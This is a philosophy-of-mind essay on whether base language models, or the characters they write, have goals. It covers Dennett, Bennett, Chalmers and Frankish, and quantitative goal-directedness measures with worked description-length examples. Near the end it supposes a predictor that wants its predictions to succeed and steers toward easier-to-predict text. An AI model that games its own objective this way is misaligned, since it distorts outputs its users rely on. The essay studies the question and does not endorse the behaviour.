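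Dennett has a fairly good answer when living Martians work the controls. The puppet may stop going to work if its operator gets bored, so the operator's wishes predict more than the puppet's do. The most predictive interpretation therefore correctly attributes the important goals to the Martian. But in Peacocke's version, a computer controls the body and there is nobody on Mars. Dennett could say that the body and the computer together make up one believer whose brain is far from its body. The distance doesn't seem to matter, since a person whose own brain controlled the body by radio would still be a person. We are bothered by the computer's reliance on a list, a problem we have already met in Block's machine.

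Dennett was impatient with critics who said that something essential was missing without saying what difference it made. In *Get Real* (1994), he describes working with engineers at MIT on a humanoid robot called Cog. The engineers wouldn't be impressed to hear that Cog lacked "intrinsic intentionality", he says, unless the critic could show that Cog would blunder about or destroy itself without it. Someone who denies that a base model has real goals can meet this challenge more easily than Cog's critics could. A system with its own goal should keep pursuing it when the subject changes, but a base model may drop David's ambitions entirely when the next prompt is a recipe.

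Stich also thinks the criterion leaves too much out, because it assumes a perfectly rational agent and people are not perfectly rational. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change, Stich assumes that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that he thinks quarters are worth 23 cents or that he is a thief. Similarly, a man with a severe allergy to chocolate can still want the chocolate bar at the checkout. Dennett could make room for such failings by assuming a less than perfect agent, but he worried that any allowance would be arbitrary, like a rule of chess that permitted a fixed number of illegal moves.

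Stich's alternative is to compare other people with ourselves. When we say what someone believes, we imagine being in a similar state and say what we would say. We can easily understand mistakes that we might make, and have trouble only with very strange ones. This looks like a better way to predict stories, because characters often make arithmetic mistakes or eat chocolate when they know they shouldn't. An observer who expected perfect arithmetic from a boy in a base model's story would often be wrong. But Stich's approach doesn't make it easier for a model to have goals. He thinks beliefs and desires are internal states that cause behaviour, and that even humans would lack them if our brains turned out not to have the right organisation.

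### Three ways to predict text

Real text predictors range from systems close to a small version of Block's table to systems that no one could replace with a table. At what point, if any, does a goal description become useful in a way that a mechanical one can't be?

The simplest is a table of three-word frequencies. To build one, a program counts how often each word follows each pair of words in a large body of text:

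p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = count(w₁ w₂ w₃) / count(w₁ w₂)

If "wrote a" occurs 1,000 times and "wrote a letter" occurs 120 times, the table gives "letter" a probability of 0.12 after "wrote a". The table can easily produce "I want to go home". But when it is given the story of Linda and David as far as "David wrote a", it uses only the last two words. The probabilities would be the same if David had no interest in the job, or if the story were about someone else. Ascribing ambition to David is therefore unnecessary, and it also misleads the observer into expecting his secret to affect the ending.

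Suppose a small neural model, with a few million weights and a context of a few hundred words, is trained on simple children's stories, and its own stories usually end with a character getting what the opening said he wanted. If Tom wants a red ball in the first sentence, an observer who thinks about Tom's wish will predict the ending much better than one who uses the frequency table. This is the chameleon's situation. The observer should rewrite the opening so that Tom stops at the toyshop window every day after school and counts his coins, with no mention of wanting anything. If Tom no longer gets the ball, a rule such as "bring back the noun that followed 'wanted'" probably explains the earlier successes, and by Bennett's condition the goal description was false. If some rewritings work and others don't, Bennett's verdict would presumably be "so-so".

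A large base model could get much further. A prompt might reveal David's interest in the job through a calendar entry, a remark by his wife, or a draft application in French. He might act on it with faint praise, by missing the deadline, or by advising Linda to apply elsewhere. Suppose the completions kept following David's interests across these changes, and stopped favouring sabotage when the prompt said that he had withdrawn his application. Each prompt that led to sabotage would give evidence that David could do something to keep Linda from the job, and in each completion he would do it, even though no shared wording linked the prompts or the completions. A description of David's goal would then capture a pattern that a description of the wording would miss. The single published ending doesn't show that a base model can manage this, but given what the best models now do, it would be surprising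 if the largest base models failed completely.

This result would stand even if researchers found the mechanism behind it. Suppose they identified one pattern of activity inside the model that appeared whenever a character had a hidden motive, and that made every kind of underhand action more probable. This would not be the single mechanism that Bennett warned about, because he defined mechanical generalisations by their inputs and outputs, and the prompts that produced the pattern would still have only their meaning in common. A hunting animal's brain presumably has to combine its different clues somewhere too. The discovery would explain how the model keeps track of David's motive, and it might satisfy people who, like Fodor, want to find a matching structure inside.

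So goal descriptions probably become useful gradually rather than at a particular size, and sooner for some kinds of text than for others. The goal in this example is David's, which leaves open whether the model has any goals.

### What a better-informed observer would say

Someone who knew the training text and the network well enough could perhaps predict every completion, even the large model's, without thinking about what anyone wanted. Dennett raised a similar worry when he asked whether it wouldn't be "intolerable" for something to be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. He admitted that he had sometimes written as if he accepted this, and he wanted to discourage that reading. Donald Davidson read Bennett's condition similarly, as implying that an animal could lose its wants when scientists discovered how it worked. Bennett answered that the condition depends on whether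 a single mechanism exists, regardless of who knows about it.

It helps to treat the two kinds of knowledge separately, starting with knowledge of the training text. Suppose that text contained the story of Linda and David word for word. An observer who had read the story could predict the lukewarm reference from memory, and one who hadn't could predict it just as accurately from David's ambition. Their predictions would differ if the prompt were changed so that David had already taken a job elsewhere. The first observer, if he thought the model was just reciting, would still expect a lukewarm reference, while the second would expect a warmer one. The model's completions would show who was right. Whether David's motive makes a difference to the completions therefore doesn't depend on what an observer knows, though his ignorance affects how confident he should be.

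Outsiders can rarely see what a commercial model was trained on, so they have good reason to distrust a successful prediction about a familiar plot.

Complete knowledge of the training text would be less help with a new story. The observer could expect the model to continue it the way similar stories in the training text continue, but would have to decide which stories count as similar. Linda's story resembles stories about people called Linda, stories about references, and stories about people who hide a conflict of interest, and these may end differently. An observer who chooses the last group is already using David's motive to make the prediction.

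An observer who also knew the network could use its internal numbers to judge which stories were similar, without thinking about motives. He would be like Dennett's Martians, who predict everything and still miss a pattern. Faint praise, a missed deadline and a "lost" form all leave Linda without the job, and the rest of the story follows from that. Someone who calculated each sentence separately would get every word right without noticing that these events were interchangeable. I find this a convincing argument that the pattern exists, but it doesn't oblige the expert to care about it. Bennett says that grouping behaviour by goals is justified partly because it "answers to our interests".

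### Quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires

The philosopher David Chalmers keeps the interpretationist's test but does not claim that whatever passes it has real beliefs. The abstract for his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes language models as "quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires". *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon 2025) quotes the definition from the paper that shares the talk's title. A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour is interpretable as that of something that believes p, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation. Quasi-desires work in the same way. Chalmers says interpretationists give these same conditions for belief and desire, but he uses them to define a new term and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs.

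This lets an engineer ask whether a model quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux or for Windows, and so which commands it is likely to use, without first settling what a belief is. It also gives Chalmers an easy reply to the objection that the test lets too much in. He agrees that simple systems can have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, quasi-believes that the apartment has a certain shape and quasi-desires to cover it. He can accept this because a system with quasi-beliefs may have no mental states at all.

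Congdon thinks that quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires are too easy to attribute to be of much interest, since even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to learn more about the person it was talking to. He also points out that someone who tells a model to act as a villain can reverse its quasi-beliefs at once, and he thinks this makes them highly context-specific predictions rather than a psychology. This matters even more for a base model, because it has no usual role to return to. I think quasi-desires can still be useful, because they may predict very well within a single story. But an observer has to say which text a quasi-desire belongs to, and mustn't assume that the same one will turn up in the next.

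Frank DeVita raises a different objection in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* He thinks that words such as "believe" and "want" suggest a human or animal psychology even when we don't intend it, and that adding "quasi-" leaves explanations that are psychological in name only. The models may have rich internal states of some other kind, which these words could lead us to miss. DeVita suggests using neutral diagrams. In his replacement for desire, a model takes a query, finds the relevant information, ranks the possible outputs and returns the one that ranks highest "relative to some goal". That phrase reintroduces the idea of desire, which he wanted to avoid. One could supply the ranking without calling it a goal, but then we would need to know where the ranking came from, which is the original difficulty.

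*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) takes the opposite view, that we may not need the prefix "quasi-". It argues that our ordinary practice of ascribing mental states gives us some reason, open to later correction, to ascribe undemanding ones such as beliefs and desires to language models. It recommends much more caution about consciousness. The disagreement with Chalmers seems to be partly about how much the ordinary word "desire" implies. On either view, we still have to find out which desires, or quasi-desires, predict a base model's completions.

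### Imitations of people

Dennett himself became worried about how readily people take the intentional stance toward chatbots. In 2019 he argued that we should be making tools, not artificial colleagues, and that the danger was forgetting the difference. In his 2023 *Atlantic* essay "The Problem with Counterfeit People", he wrote that we naturally treat anything that talks sensibly as a person, and that even experts find this almost impossible to resist. He compared programs that imitate people to counterfeit money and wanted laws against making them or passing them off as real.

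The worry is an old one. Block describes an early program, written by Joseph Weizenbaum, that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might output a question about what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that we become more prone to such mistakes as the imitation improves, and that words like "knows" and "believes" encourage them. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, suggest an evolutionary reason: failing to notice a real mind may have harmed our ancestors more than imagining one.

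Dennett calls chatbots counterfeit, though by his own criterion they are believers if the intentional stance works on them. These claims are compatible because we can be tempted to take the stance towards a program even when we can't predict as much with it as we can for a person. When a friend says that she will meet us on Tuesday, we can predict that she will leave the house, catch a bus and be annoyed if we are late. When a character in a base model's completion says the same thing, we can predict only how the text might continue.

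Because base models imitate human text, they are a special case when we look for evidence of goals. Purposeful-looking behaviour is evidence of goals only to the extent that it is more likely in a system that has them than in one that doesn't. A squirrel burying nuts isn't copying a description of squirrels, so its behaviour is hard to explain without mentioning food. But any system that reproduces human text will produce pleas, plans and declarations of love, because people wrote so many of them. They are no better evidence of what a base model wants than its order for an omelette was. A much better test is to change David's circumstances and see whether his actions change with them, because crude copying fails it.

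A very good imitation would pass that test too. Whether it would then have goals depends partly on whether a system's history matters, and Bennett and Dennett disagree about this. Dennett held that a machine has its desires only because of what its owners want it for, and an animal because of what evolution selected it to do. Bennett objected that people ascribed wants to animals for centuries before anyone had heard of evolution. He thought only the pattern of behavior counts, including how the animal would behave in other circumstances. If he is right, it doesn't matter that a base model acquired the pattern by copying, but if Dennett is right, it matters a good deal, because training never rewarded the model for getting David what he wanted. If the original text had David write a glowing letter and lose the job, training would have made the model more likely to produce that ending.

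## Measuring whether a goal description earns its cost

A short proof shows that every base model perfectly maximises some reward. Finding a goal that fits a model's behaviour is therefore not, by itself, evidence of anything.

### A reward that every model maximises

Suppose an agent produces a text x with probability q(x) and gets a reward r(x) for it. Suppose it also prefers, other things being equal, to spread its probability over many texts. Entropy measures that spread, so the agent maximises expected reward plus entropy:

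J(q) = Σ q(x) · r(x) − Σ q(x) · ln q(x)

Let Z be the sum of exp(r(x)) over all texts, and let q*(x) = exp(r(x))/Z. Then r(x) = ln q*(x) + ln Z, and substituting this into J gives:

J(q) = ln Z − Σ q(x) · ln [q(x)/q*(x)]

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q and q* are the same and positive otherwise. Since ln Z doesn't depend on q, the agent does best by choosing q*, which is proportional to exp(r).

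If a base model gives each text x the probability p(x), we can set r(x) = ln p(x). Then exp(r(x)) = p(x), so Z is 1 and q* is p. The model therefore gives every text exactly the same probability as an agent with that reward would.

In the textbook's four-word example, the rewards are −0.82 for "all", −1.11 for "the", −1.90 for "your" and −2.53 for "that". An agent that always wrote "all" would score −0.82, because its choices have no entropy to add to the reward. One that chose among the four words with equal probability would score −0.20. One that copied the model's probabilities would score 0, the highest possible score.

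Developers often use this objective in post-training, where they maximise reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model π₀. The best distribution is π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)/Z, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats as a prior updated on evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the result in the same way as above. The trick works here too, because the reward β · ln [p(x)/π₀(x)] makes p the best distribution, for any p whose possible outputs are all possible under π₀.

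Some researchers conclude more than this mathematics supports. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that any language model trained by next-token prediction already contains "a powerful generalist reward model". According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), their proof treats each token as an action and assumes that near-optimal experts wrote the training text. The proof treats the model's raw token scores as the long-run values of those actions and works backwards to a reward for each token. *LC-ERD* (2026) makes a similar argument and concludes that the reward captures the "logical consistency of the data".

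But the algebra doesn't depend on logic. A table of three-word frequencies also has log probabilities, so it has the same kind of reward, even if the table was built from gibberish. A fair die maximises a reward of ln(1/6) per face. The reward that Li and colleagues recover may be a good substitute for expensive human ratings, but its existence doesn't distinguish a model with goals from one without. It also doesn't help anyone predict the model, because stating the reward requires already knowing p.

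Any measure of goals therefore has to exclude these made-to-fit rewards. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) mentions two ways to do this, penalising complicated goals and allowing only goals about something other than the system's own actions. A third is to change the consequences of the system's actions and see whether its behaviour changes too.

### Charging for complexity

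*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's view, says that beliefs and desires predict behaviour unusually well "for how simple they are". Description length makes this exact by adding the bits needed to state a description to the bits needed to specify the behaviour given that description. If the description gave probability p to the behaviour that occurred, specifying that behaviour takes −log₂ p bits. Dennett used the same idea informally in his example of the noisy black bars.

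Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, applied it to the choice between stances. A device, in their sense, is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent is a goal together with the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for that goal, with some rate of error. Each candidate device d starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ(d)), where ℓ(d) is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves its weight. The total for devices is:

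M_d = Σ 2^(−ℓ(d)) · P(behaviour | d)

A matching sum over goals gives M_g. If agents and devices start out equally likely, then:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

One test of this used a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The candidate goals were the four balloons, and the candidate devices determined each move from the triangle's last move and whatever was directly in front of it. Converted to bits, the description length for running in circles for 25 steps was 26 as a device and 54 as an agent. For going straight to the magenta balloon, it was 26 as a device and 16 as an agent, which makes the odds nearly a thousand to one in favour of the agent.

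Another case is relevant to base models. The triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Describing its path took 133 bits when it was treated as an agent with a fixed goal, 93 as a device, and 44 as an agent that could change goals. So a system can change goals and still count as an agent, provided the changes are rare. Each change makes the description longer, and a switch at step 100 among four goals adds about 9 bits. A base model may move from David's ambitions to a recipe within seconds, so the bits added by switching could easily cancel out the bits saved by describing it in terms of goals.

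In the other case, the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, and the method gave a 92% probability that it was a device. The device description took 204 bits and the agent description 208, but listing 100 random moves in four directions takes only 200. The 92% reflects only that the device description was shorter than the agent description, though both were longer than the plain list. Anyone who applies this method to a base model should include chance as a competing explanation.

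The penalty is also partly a choice. If the list of devices includes every possible program, it includes programs that work out the best action for a goal. Any agent can then also be described as a device, with a fixed extra penalty, so the agent description can never beat the device description by more than that amount. Orseau and colleagues consider penalizing devices for computing time as well. But if agents' planning time is not penalized, nearly everything may look like an agent, so they suggest doubling the penalty for the length of a goal to compensate.

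To run the method on a base model, a researcher would need a list of goals, a list of rival rules, a length for each, and a way to tell which action best serves each goal. A program can calculate the best action on a grid. In the story of Linda and David, a person or another program would have to judge whether a lukewarm reference serves David better than a warm one, without knowing which the model wrote.

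A goal description has to beat other short descriptions, such as a tally of similar stories, because being shorter than the model's own weights is too easy a test. Orseau and colleagues point out that AlphaGo's policy network, which chooses go moves without searching ahead, takes a huge list of numbers to describe mechanically, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short. A base model with ten billion weights at 16 bits each takes 160 billion bits to write out, so almost any sentence about goals is shorter.

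If the weights saved one bit per token compared with the best short description, they would make up for their own length after 160 billion tokens, and beyond that they would be the better description. Dennett left it unclear whether running a copy of a system counts as a rival way to predict it. Judged by description length, a copy is far too long for predicting a hundred choices but may be the best description available for predicting a trillion tokens.

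### Changing the consequences

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that compression can't identify an agent that makes only one yes-or-no choice, because the behaviour is already too short to compress. They also object that Orseau's method considers only what a system actually did, which doesn't show whether the system suits a goal merely by accident. For example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to reducing the flow of water.

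Kenton and colleagues count something as an agent if changing the effects of its actions would change how it behaves. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent by this test, because it would not be bigger if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses to go left, the probability is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has had time to learn this. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left.

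A further experiment separates what the mouse wants as an end from what it wants as a means. The experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

Both experiments can be adapted to stories. For the first, the prompt could say that Nexus Corp always rejects candidates with glowing references. If David wants the job, he should now write Linda a glowing reference, but an observer relying on how such stories usually go would still expect faint praise. For the second, the prompt could say that the company has already promised the job to the chairman's nephew. If David wanted the job, he would no longer have a reason to hurt Linda's chances, but if he simply resented her, he might keep doing it.

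These experiments test David, and the conclusion about the model itself is different. Kenton and colleagues say that a trained policy is generally not an agent by their definition, because its weights are frozen and it can't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. The training process does adapt, since different training conditions would have produced a different policy, so the policy and its training together can count as an agent. A base model is also frozen once training ends. If a user began deleting every completion that contained a lie, the model would keep producing lies at the same rate unless the deletions somehow showed up in its prompts. A finished base model can get information about changed consequences only through its prompt, and that information changes what the characters do.

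The method is hard to apply because the researcher must list the relevant variables, be able to change how each one depends on the others, and make sure the system can find out about the changes. It is guaranteed to find the right agents only if each agent always responds optimally, which few characters in fiction do. The results also depend on which variables are listed. If the list leaves out what an agent ultimately wants, the method labels a step towards it as the goal. The method also merges agents who want the same thing, so it would count two conspirators in a story as one.

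### Scoring a goal against chance

MacDermott and colleagues wanted a score rather than a yes or no, and they based it directly on Dennett's criterion. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a system with behaviour π and a proposed goal U, it is:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ ( log π′(D | what the system observes) − log (1/n_D) ) ]

D is a decision and n_D is the number of options it offers. The sum runs over all decisions, and E_π is the average over what the system actually does. The candidates π′ are models of an agent pursuing U with various degrees of success. For each degree, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves it, which adds no assumptions beyond the goal and how well the agent pursues it. With a single decision, such an agent picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × expected U), where β represents its competence.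 The score is how much better the best of these models predicts the system's behaviour than guessing evenly among the options.

In their worked example, a mouse with two options moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting β is ln 2, because e^β/(e^β + e^(−β)) is then 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The average log probability is 0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 = −0.50. Giving each option a probability of 0.5 yields ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19 nats, or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69 nats, or one bit.

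Multiplying the goal by a constant doesn't change the score, and a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. A mouse that reliably avoids the cheese scores as high as one that reliably finds it, because both are equally predictable from the cheese. Easy goals also tend to score lower, because satisfying a goal that most behaviour would satisfy is weak evidence that the system was pursuing it. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world from one square to three, the score for reaching it fell from 37.8 to 16.8, although the policy was optimal both times.

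If the observer doesn't know the goal, MEG takes the highest score over a class of goals. That class could include a reward made to fit the system's behavior. If the class is rich enough in goals about the system's own actions, every system that behaves the same way each time gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that computing the score for a language model "with respect to the text it outputs" would not be very insightful.

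That is a serious restriction, since a base model does nothing except output text. A researcher can get around it by scoring the model on something that happens as a result of the text. For David, the decision could be what kind of reference he writes, and the outcome could be who gets the job. The researcher would stop the story just before he writes, insert either a warm letter or a lukewarm one, and have the model continue the story many times from each to see how often David is hired. These frequencies give the expected value of each letter. The researcher would then check whether the model, when no letter is inserted, tends to write the kind that does David more good. The same model would be writing both the letter and its consequences, so it would be better to have someone else write the rest of the story.

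MEG can't easily separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects an outcome only through an intermediate step, the system scores at least as high for the step as for the outcome. If the letter can affect David's prospects only by affecting Linda's, "David wants Linda to fail" will score at least as well as "David wants the job". Kenton's experiment with the chairman's nephew could distinguish the two goals.

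The later studies that measured goals in language models all used post-trained ones. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, gave models from three companies block-building tasks and computed:

GD = (return achieved − return from random actions) / (best return possible with the model's abilities − return from random actions)

This measure separates a lack of effort from a lack of ability, because a model that fully uses its limited abilities still scores 1. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B in grid worlds and examined its internal activity. They say there is still "no established methodology for reliably attributing goals to agentic systems". *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) inferred a reward from models trained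 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and limited the reward to a weighted sum of features.

None of these designs transfers directly to a base model. Everitt and colleagues assign a task in the prompt, but a base model may continue the prompt with another task. Their correction for ability is also hard to apply to a character. A model that can write a brilliant schemer may still write David as a bad one because the story suggests he is.

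### A hundred stories in bits

A constructed example shows how these measures would compare descriptions of a base model. The numbers are invented. Suppose a researcher collects 100 story openings, each of which stops where a character must choose between two actions. The model continues each story once, and someone records the choice. If an observer who is right a fraction a of the time also assigns probability a to each prediction, the average cost per choice is:

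−a · log₂ a − (1 − a) · log₂ (1 − a)

Guessing evenly on 100 two-way choices takes 100 bits, one per choice. An observer who uses genre statistics and is right 70% of the time needs 0.51 bits for each success and 1.74 for each failure, or 88 in total. An observer who works from the characters' goals and is right 90% of the time needs 0.15 bits for each success and 3.32 for each failure, or 47 in total, plus the bits needed to state the goal description.

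| Description | Right | Bits for the choices | Bits to state it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Genre statistics | 70% | 88 | 10 | 98 |
| Character goals, by one general rule | 90% | 47 | 30 | 77 |
| Character goals, listed one by one | 90% | 47 | 300 | 347 |
| One goal for the whole model | 52% | 99.9 | 10 | 110 |

The general rule is roughly to work out from the opening what the character wants and expect the action that serves it. This rule beats the genre statistics by 21 bits. By Orseau's formula, the odds would be more than two million to one in favour of the goal description if the two descriptions were equally plausible before counting the bits needed to state them.

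Listing the goals separately removes this advantage. If each goal is one of eight options, naming it takes 3 bits, so naming a hundred takes 300. Even at one bit per goal, the total would be 147 bits, while the observer could list the choices directly, without errors, in 100. Character goals are worth ascribing only if the observer can find them with a rule that works across stories.

A single goal for the whole model, such as a wish for kindness to win, predicts poorly here because it favors the same kind of outcome in every story, while the characters want different things. Being right 52% of the time saves about a tenth of a bit over all 100 stories, which is less than even the shortest statement of the goal would take.

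The number of stories matters as well. The general rule saves 0.53 bits per choice compared with chance, so it needs 57 stories to make up for the 30 bits needed to state it. With only 20 stories, chance would take 20 bits in total, genre statistics 28 and character goals 39, so the observer should ascribe no goals. With 1,000 stories, genre statistics would take 891 bits and character goals 499. This makes Dennett's demand for voluminous predictions precise, since a goal has to predict enough choices to save more bits than its description takes.

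Overconfidence can also eliminate the advantage. If the observer were right 90% of the time but claimed to be 99% sure, each mistake would contribute 6.6 bits to the total. The total would rise from 77 to 98 bits, no better than with the genre statistics.

### What the rival is and what each side may read

The character goals' 21-bit lead depends on a weak comparison. Suppose better genre statistics were right 88% of the time and took 20 bits to state. Their total would be 53 + 20 = 73 bits, less than the character goals' total, despite slightly lower accuracy. A researcher who tested goals only against chance would miss this. MEG uses even guessing as its baseline, which is especially weak for raw text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even guessing takes 15.6 bits per token, so merely specifying that the text is English would save many bits. Limiting the test to two fluent, plausible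 actions removes that gain.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like these that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They argue that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. One problem is granularity, since a mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Another is that agents respond to one another. If one mouse sees another walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. The same problem is common in stories, where David's best letter, for example, depends on what he thinks Linda suspects.

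Description length helps decide how detailed a goal description should be. "David wants the job and wants Linda never to find out" takes more bits to state than "David wants the job", so the longer version is justified only if it predicts enough additional choices to offset its extra length. If both versions predict the choices in the sampled stories equally well, the shorter one scores better, and an observer who wants to know more must write new openings. Dennett could accept that the score only measures fit, because on his view having a goal consists in that kind of fit. The result is a matter of fact once everyone has agreed on the stories, the rivals and the way of counting bits, but in a close case those choices could decide the answer.

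The 30-bit figure for the general rule also leaves out the knowledge needed to apply it. Thirty bits is less than four letters of ordinary computer text, and the rule can be that short only for an observer who already understands wanting, jobs and references. A computer starting from nothing would need a vast amount of information before it could apply the rule. It would need much of the same information to recognise a story about office rivals, so most of it is common to both descriptions and cancels out when they are compared. Any knowledge of people that the goal rule needs and the genre rule doesn't would remain, and nobody knows how many bits that is.

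Both the goal rule and its rival should be allowed to use the whole prompt. If only the goal rule may use the calendar entry that reveals David's interest in the job, its success may show only that the entry was informative. The rival could use the same entry as a cue, for instance by counting how stories end when one character hides an appointment from another. Neither rule may use the completion it is meant to predict. An observer who fits the goals to the completions has taken at least one bit from each of the 100 answers, so at least 100 bits should be counted against the goal description.

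## Whether a base model wants to predict the next token

A base model writes weather tables and recipes as well as stories, so a goal of the model as a whole has to help an observer predict all of these outputs. The obvious candidate is accurate prediction, the only thing training improved. Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022) quotes Chalmers's remark that GPT-3, an early base model, seemed to have no goals or preferences "beyond completing text".

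Dennett's rule is to ascribe the desires a system ought to have, given its purpose, and prediction is the closest thing a base model has to a purpose. Ascribing a desire to predict also gives right answers where other ascriptions fail. Suppose a model trained on millions of chess transcripts is prompted with a game between two beginners. An observer who thinks the model wants to predict the transcript will expect blunders, and will be right more often than one who thinks it wants to win and expects good moves.

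### The design stance in other words

In a footnote to *What are large language models doing?*, the philosopher Keith Frankish (2024) considers ascribing this goal to a model and rejects the idea. He argues that an observer could use the goal to predict the model's output only by also ascribing very detailed beliefs about which words follow which in the text at hand. For example, knowing that a model wants to predict what follows "So long and thanks for" doesn't help someone who doesn't know that it expects "all". Frankish thinks this method is too fine-grained to improve much on the design stance and, given how developers build these models, is effectively the same thing. The forum post *Making the "stance" explicit* likewise says that one could describe a base model as wanting to minimise prediction error, but that this adds nothing to the design stance.

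The same objection doesn't apply to a chess computer, even though people built it to win at chess. Assuming that it wants to win lets an observer predict its move by working out the best one, which takes much less calculation than following its program. With a base model, the intentional and design stances lead to the same calculation. Whether the observer assumes that the model wants to predict text or that developers trained it to do so, the observer expects it to give likely continuations a high probability, and has to estimate which continuations are likely.

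Dennett requires an intentional description to supply predictions that no other description supplies as efficiently. Saying that a base model wants to predict the next token takes about as many bits as the design description and saves exactly as many, so it does not meet this requirement. Saying that lightning wants to reach the ground failed for a similar reason. Frankish allows that several compatible interpretations of a system can each pick out a real pattern, so a defender could reply that the model has the goal and the design stance merely describes it differently. That reply would not make the intentional description more efficient.

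The forum post also warns against the opposite mistake of saying that "GPT is just a text predictor." Developers did train the model to predict text, but "just" implies that no other description could be useful, which needs a separate argument.

### Frankish's chat game

Frankish ascribes one desire to chatbots. He uses "LLM" to mean a language model connected to a chatbot, and his examples come from ChatGPT. He begins with the problem that we can predict a chatbot's answers well by treating it as a speaker with beliefs, but speakers usually talk because they want to inform, persuade or comfort someone. Dennett's method derives desires from needs, and a chatbot has no needs that informing anyone would satisfy.

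Frankish's solution is to compare the chatbot to a chess computer, which doesn't play for enjoyment or company. The simplest motive to ascribe to it is a desire to play chess. Similarly, Frankish says, a chatbot wants to play the "chat game". Its one player receives text from an unknown source and must reply cooperatively by the standards of human conversation. Frankish takes these standards from the philosopher Paul Grice: a reply should be suitably informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Instructions can change the rules for a session. For example, a request for fiction relaxes the rule about truth, and a request for verse relaxes the rule about clarity. On this view, a chatbot has many beliefs but only one basic desire, which is to play the chat game.

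An observer who assumes that a base model is playing the chat game can make predictions that wouldn't follow from assuming only that it wants to predict text. For example, if someone asks where Balzac was married, the observer can expect a short, relevant and probably true answer.

Base models often break the rules of cooperative conversation. The early GPT model, for example, answered a request about the moon landing with an irrelevant request about gravity. A base model will probably continue the first half of a web forum quarrel with insults, and a page from a conspiracy site with falsehoods. It has no general tendency to cooperate with whoever supplied the prompt.

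Frankish could reply that every prompt changes the rules, as an instruction to write fiction does. The rule of relevance would then not apply to the forum quarrel, nor truth to the conspiracy page, nor clarity to a badly drafted contract. But the only rule common to every session would be to write whatever suits the document, which is again the wish to predict text. The chat game describes a base model well when the prompt contains fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant, but stops doing so when the prompt changes. Frankish himself describes post-training with human feedback as improving a chatbot's performance at the game.

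### A choice between two continuations

"Wants to predict" can also mean that the model wants its predictions to succeed, which the design stance doesn't imply. A person who wanted to forecast the weather successfully could learn more about it, or could move to a desert, where the weather is easier to predict. A language model that wanted its predictions to succeed might likewise write text that was easy to predict.

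Suppose a model has reached a point where two continuations are possible. Option A has a probability of 0.6, and the ten tokens after it cost 3 bits of surprise each. Option B has a probability of 0.4, and the ten tokens after it cost only 0.5 bits each. The total surprise is:

A: −log₂ 0.6 + 10 × 3 = 0.7 + 30 = 30.7 bits

B: −log₂ 0.4 + 10 × 0.5 = 1.3 + 5 = 6.3 bits

Suppose the next token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the ten tokens after B would be much easier to predict than the ten after A. An accurate predictor assigns 0.6 and 0.4, so a program that samples from it will write A about 60 times in 100. A system that minimised the total surprise of its own output would write B every time, because the easier tokens that follow would more than make up for B being slightly less likely.

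Weaker steering would show up too. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, give a formula that adjusts each token's probability according to how uncertain the rest of the text would be. They want it for a different purpose, to stop long texts from becoming incoherent, but it describes a steering system well. In simplified form:

new probability ∝ p^(1 + α) · 2^(−α · H)

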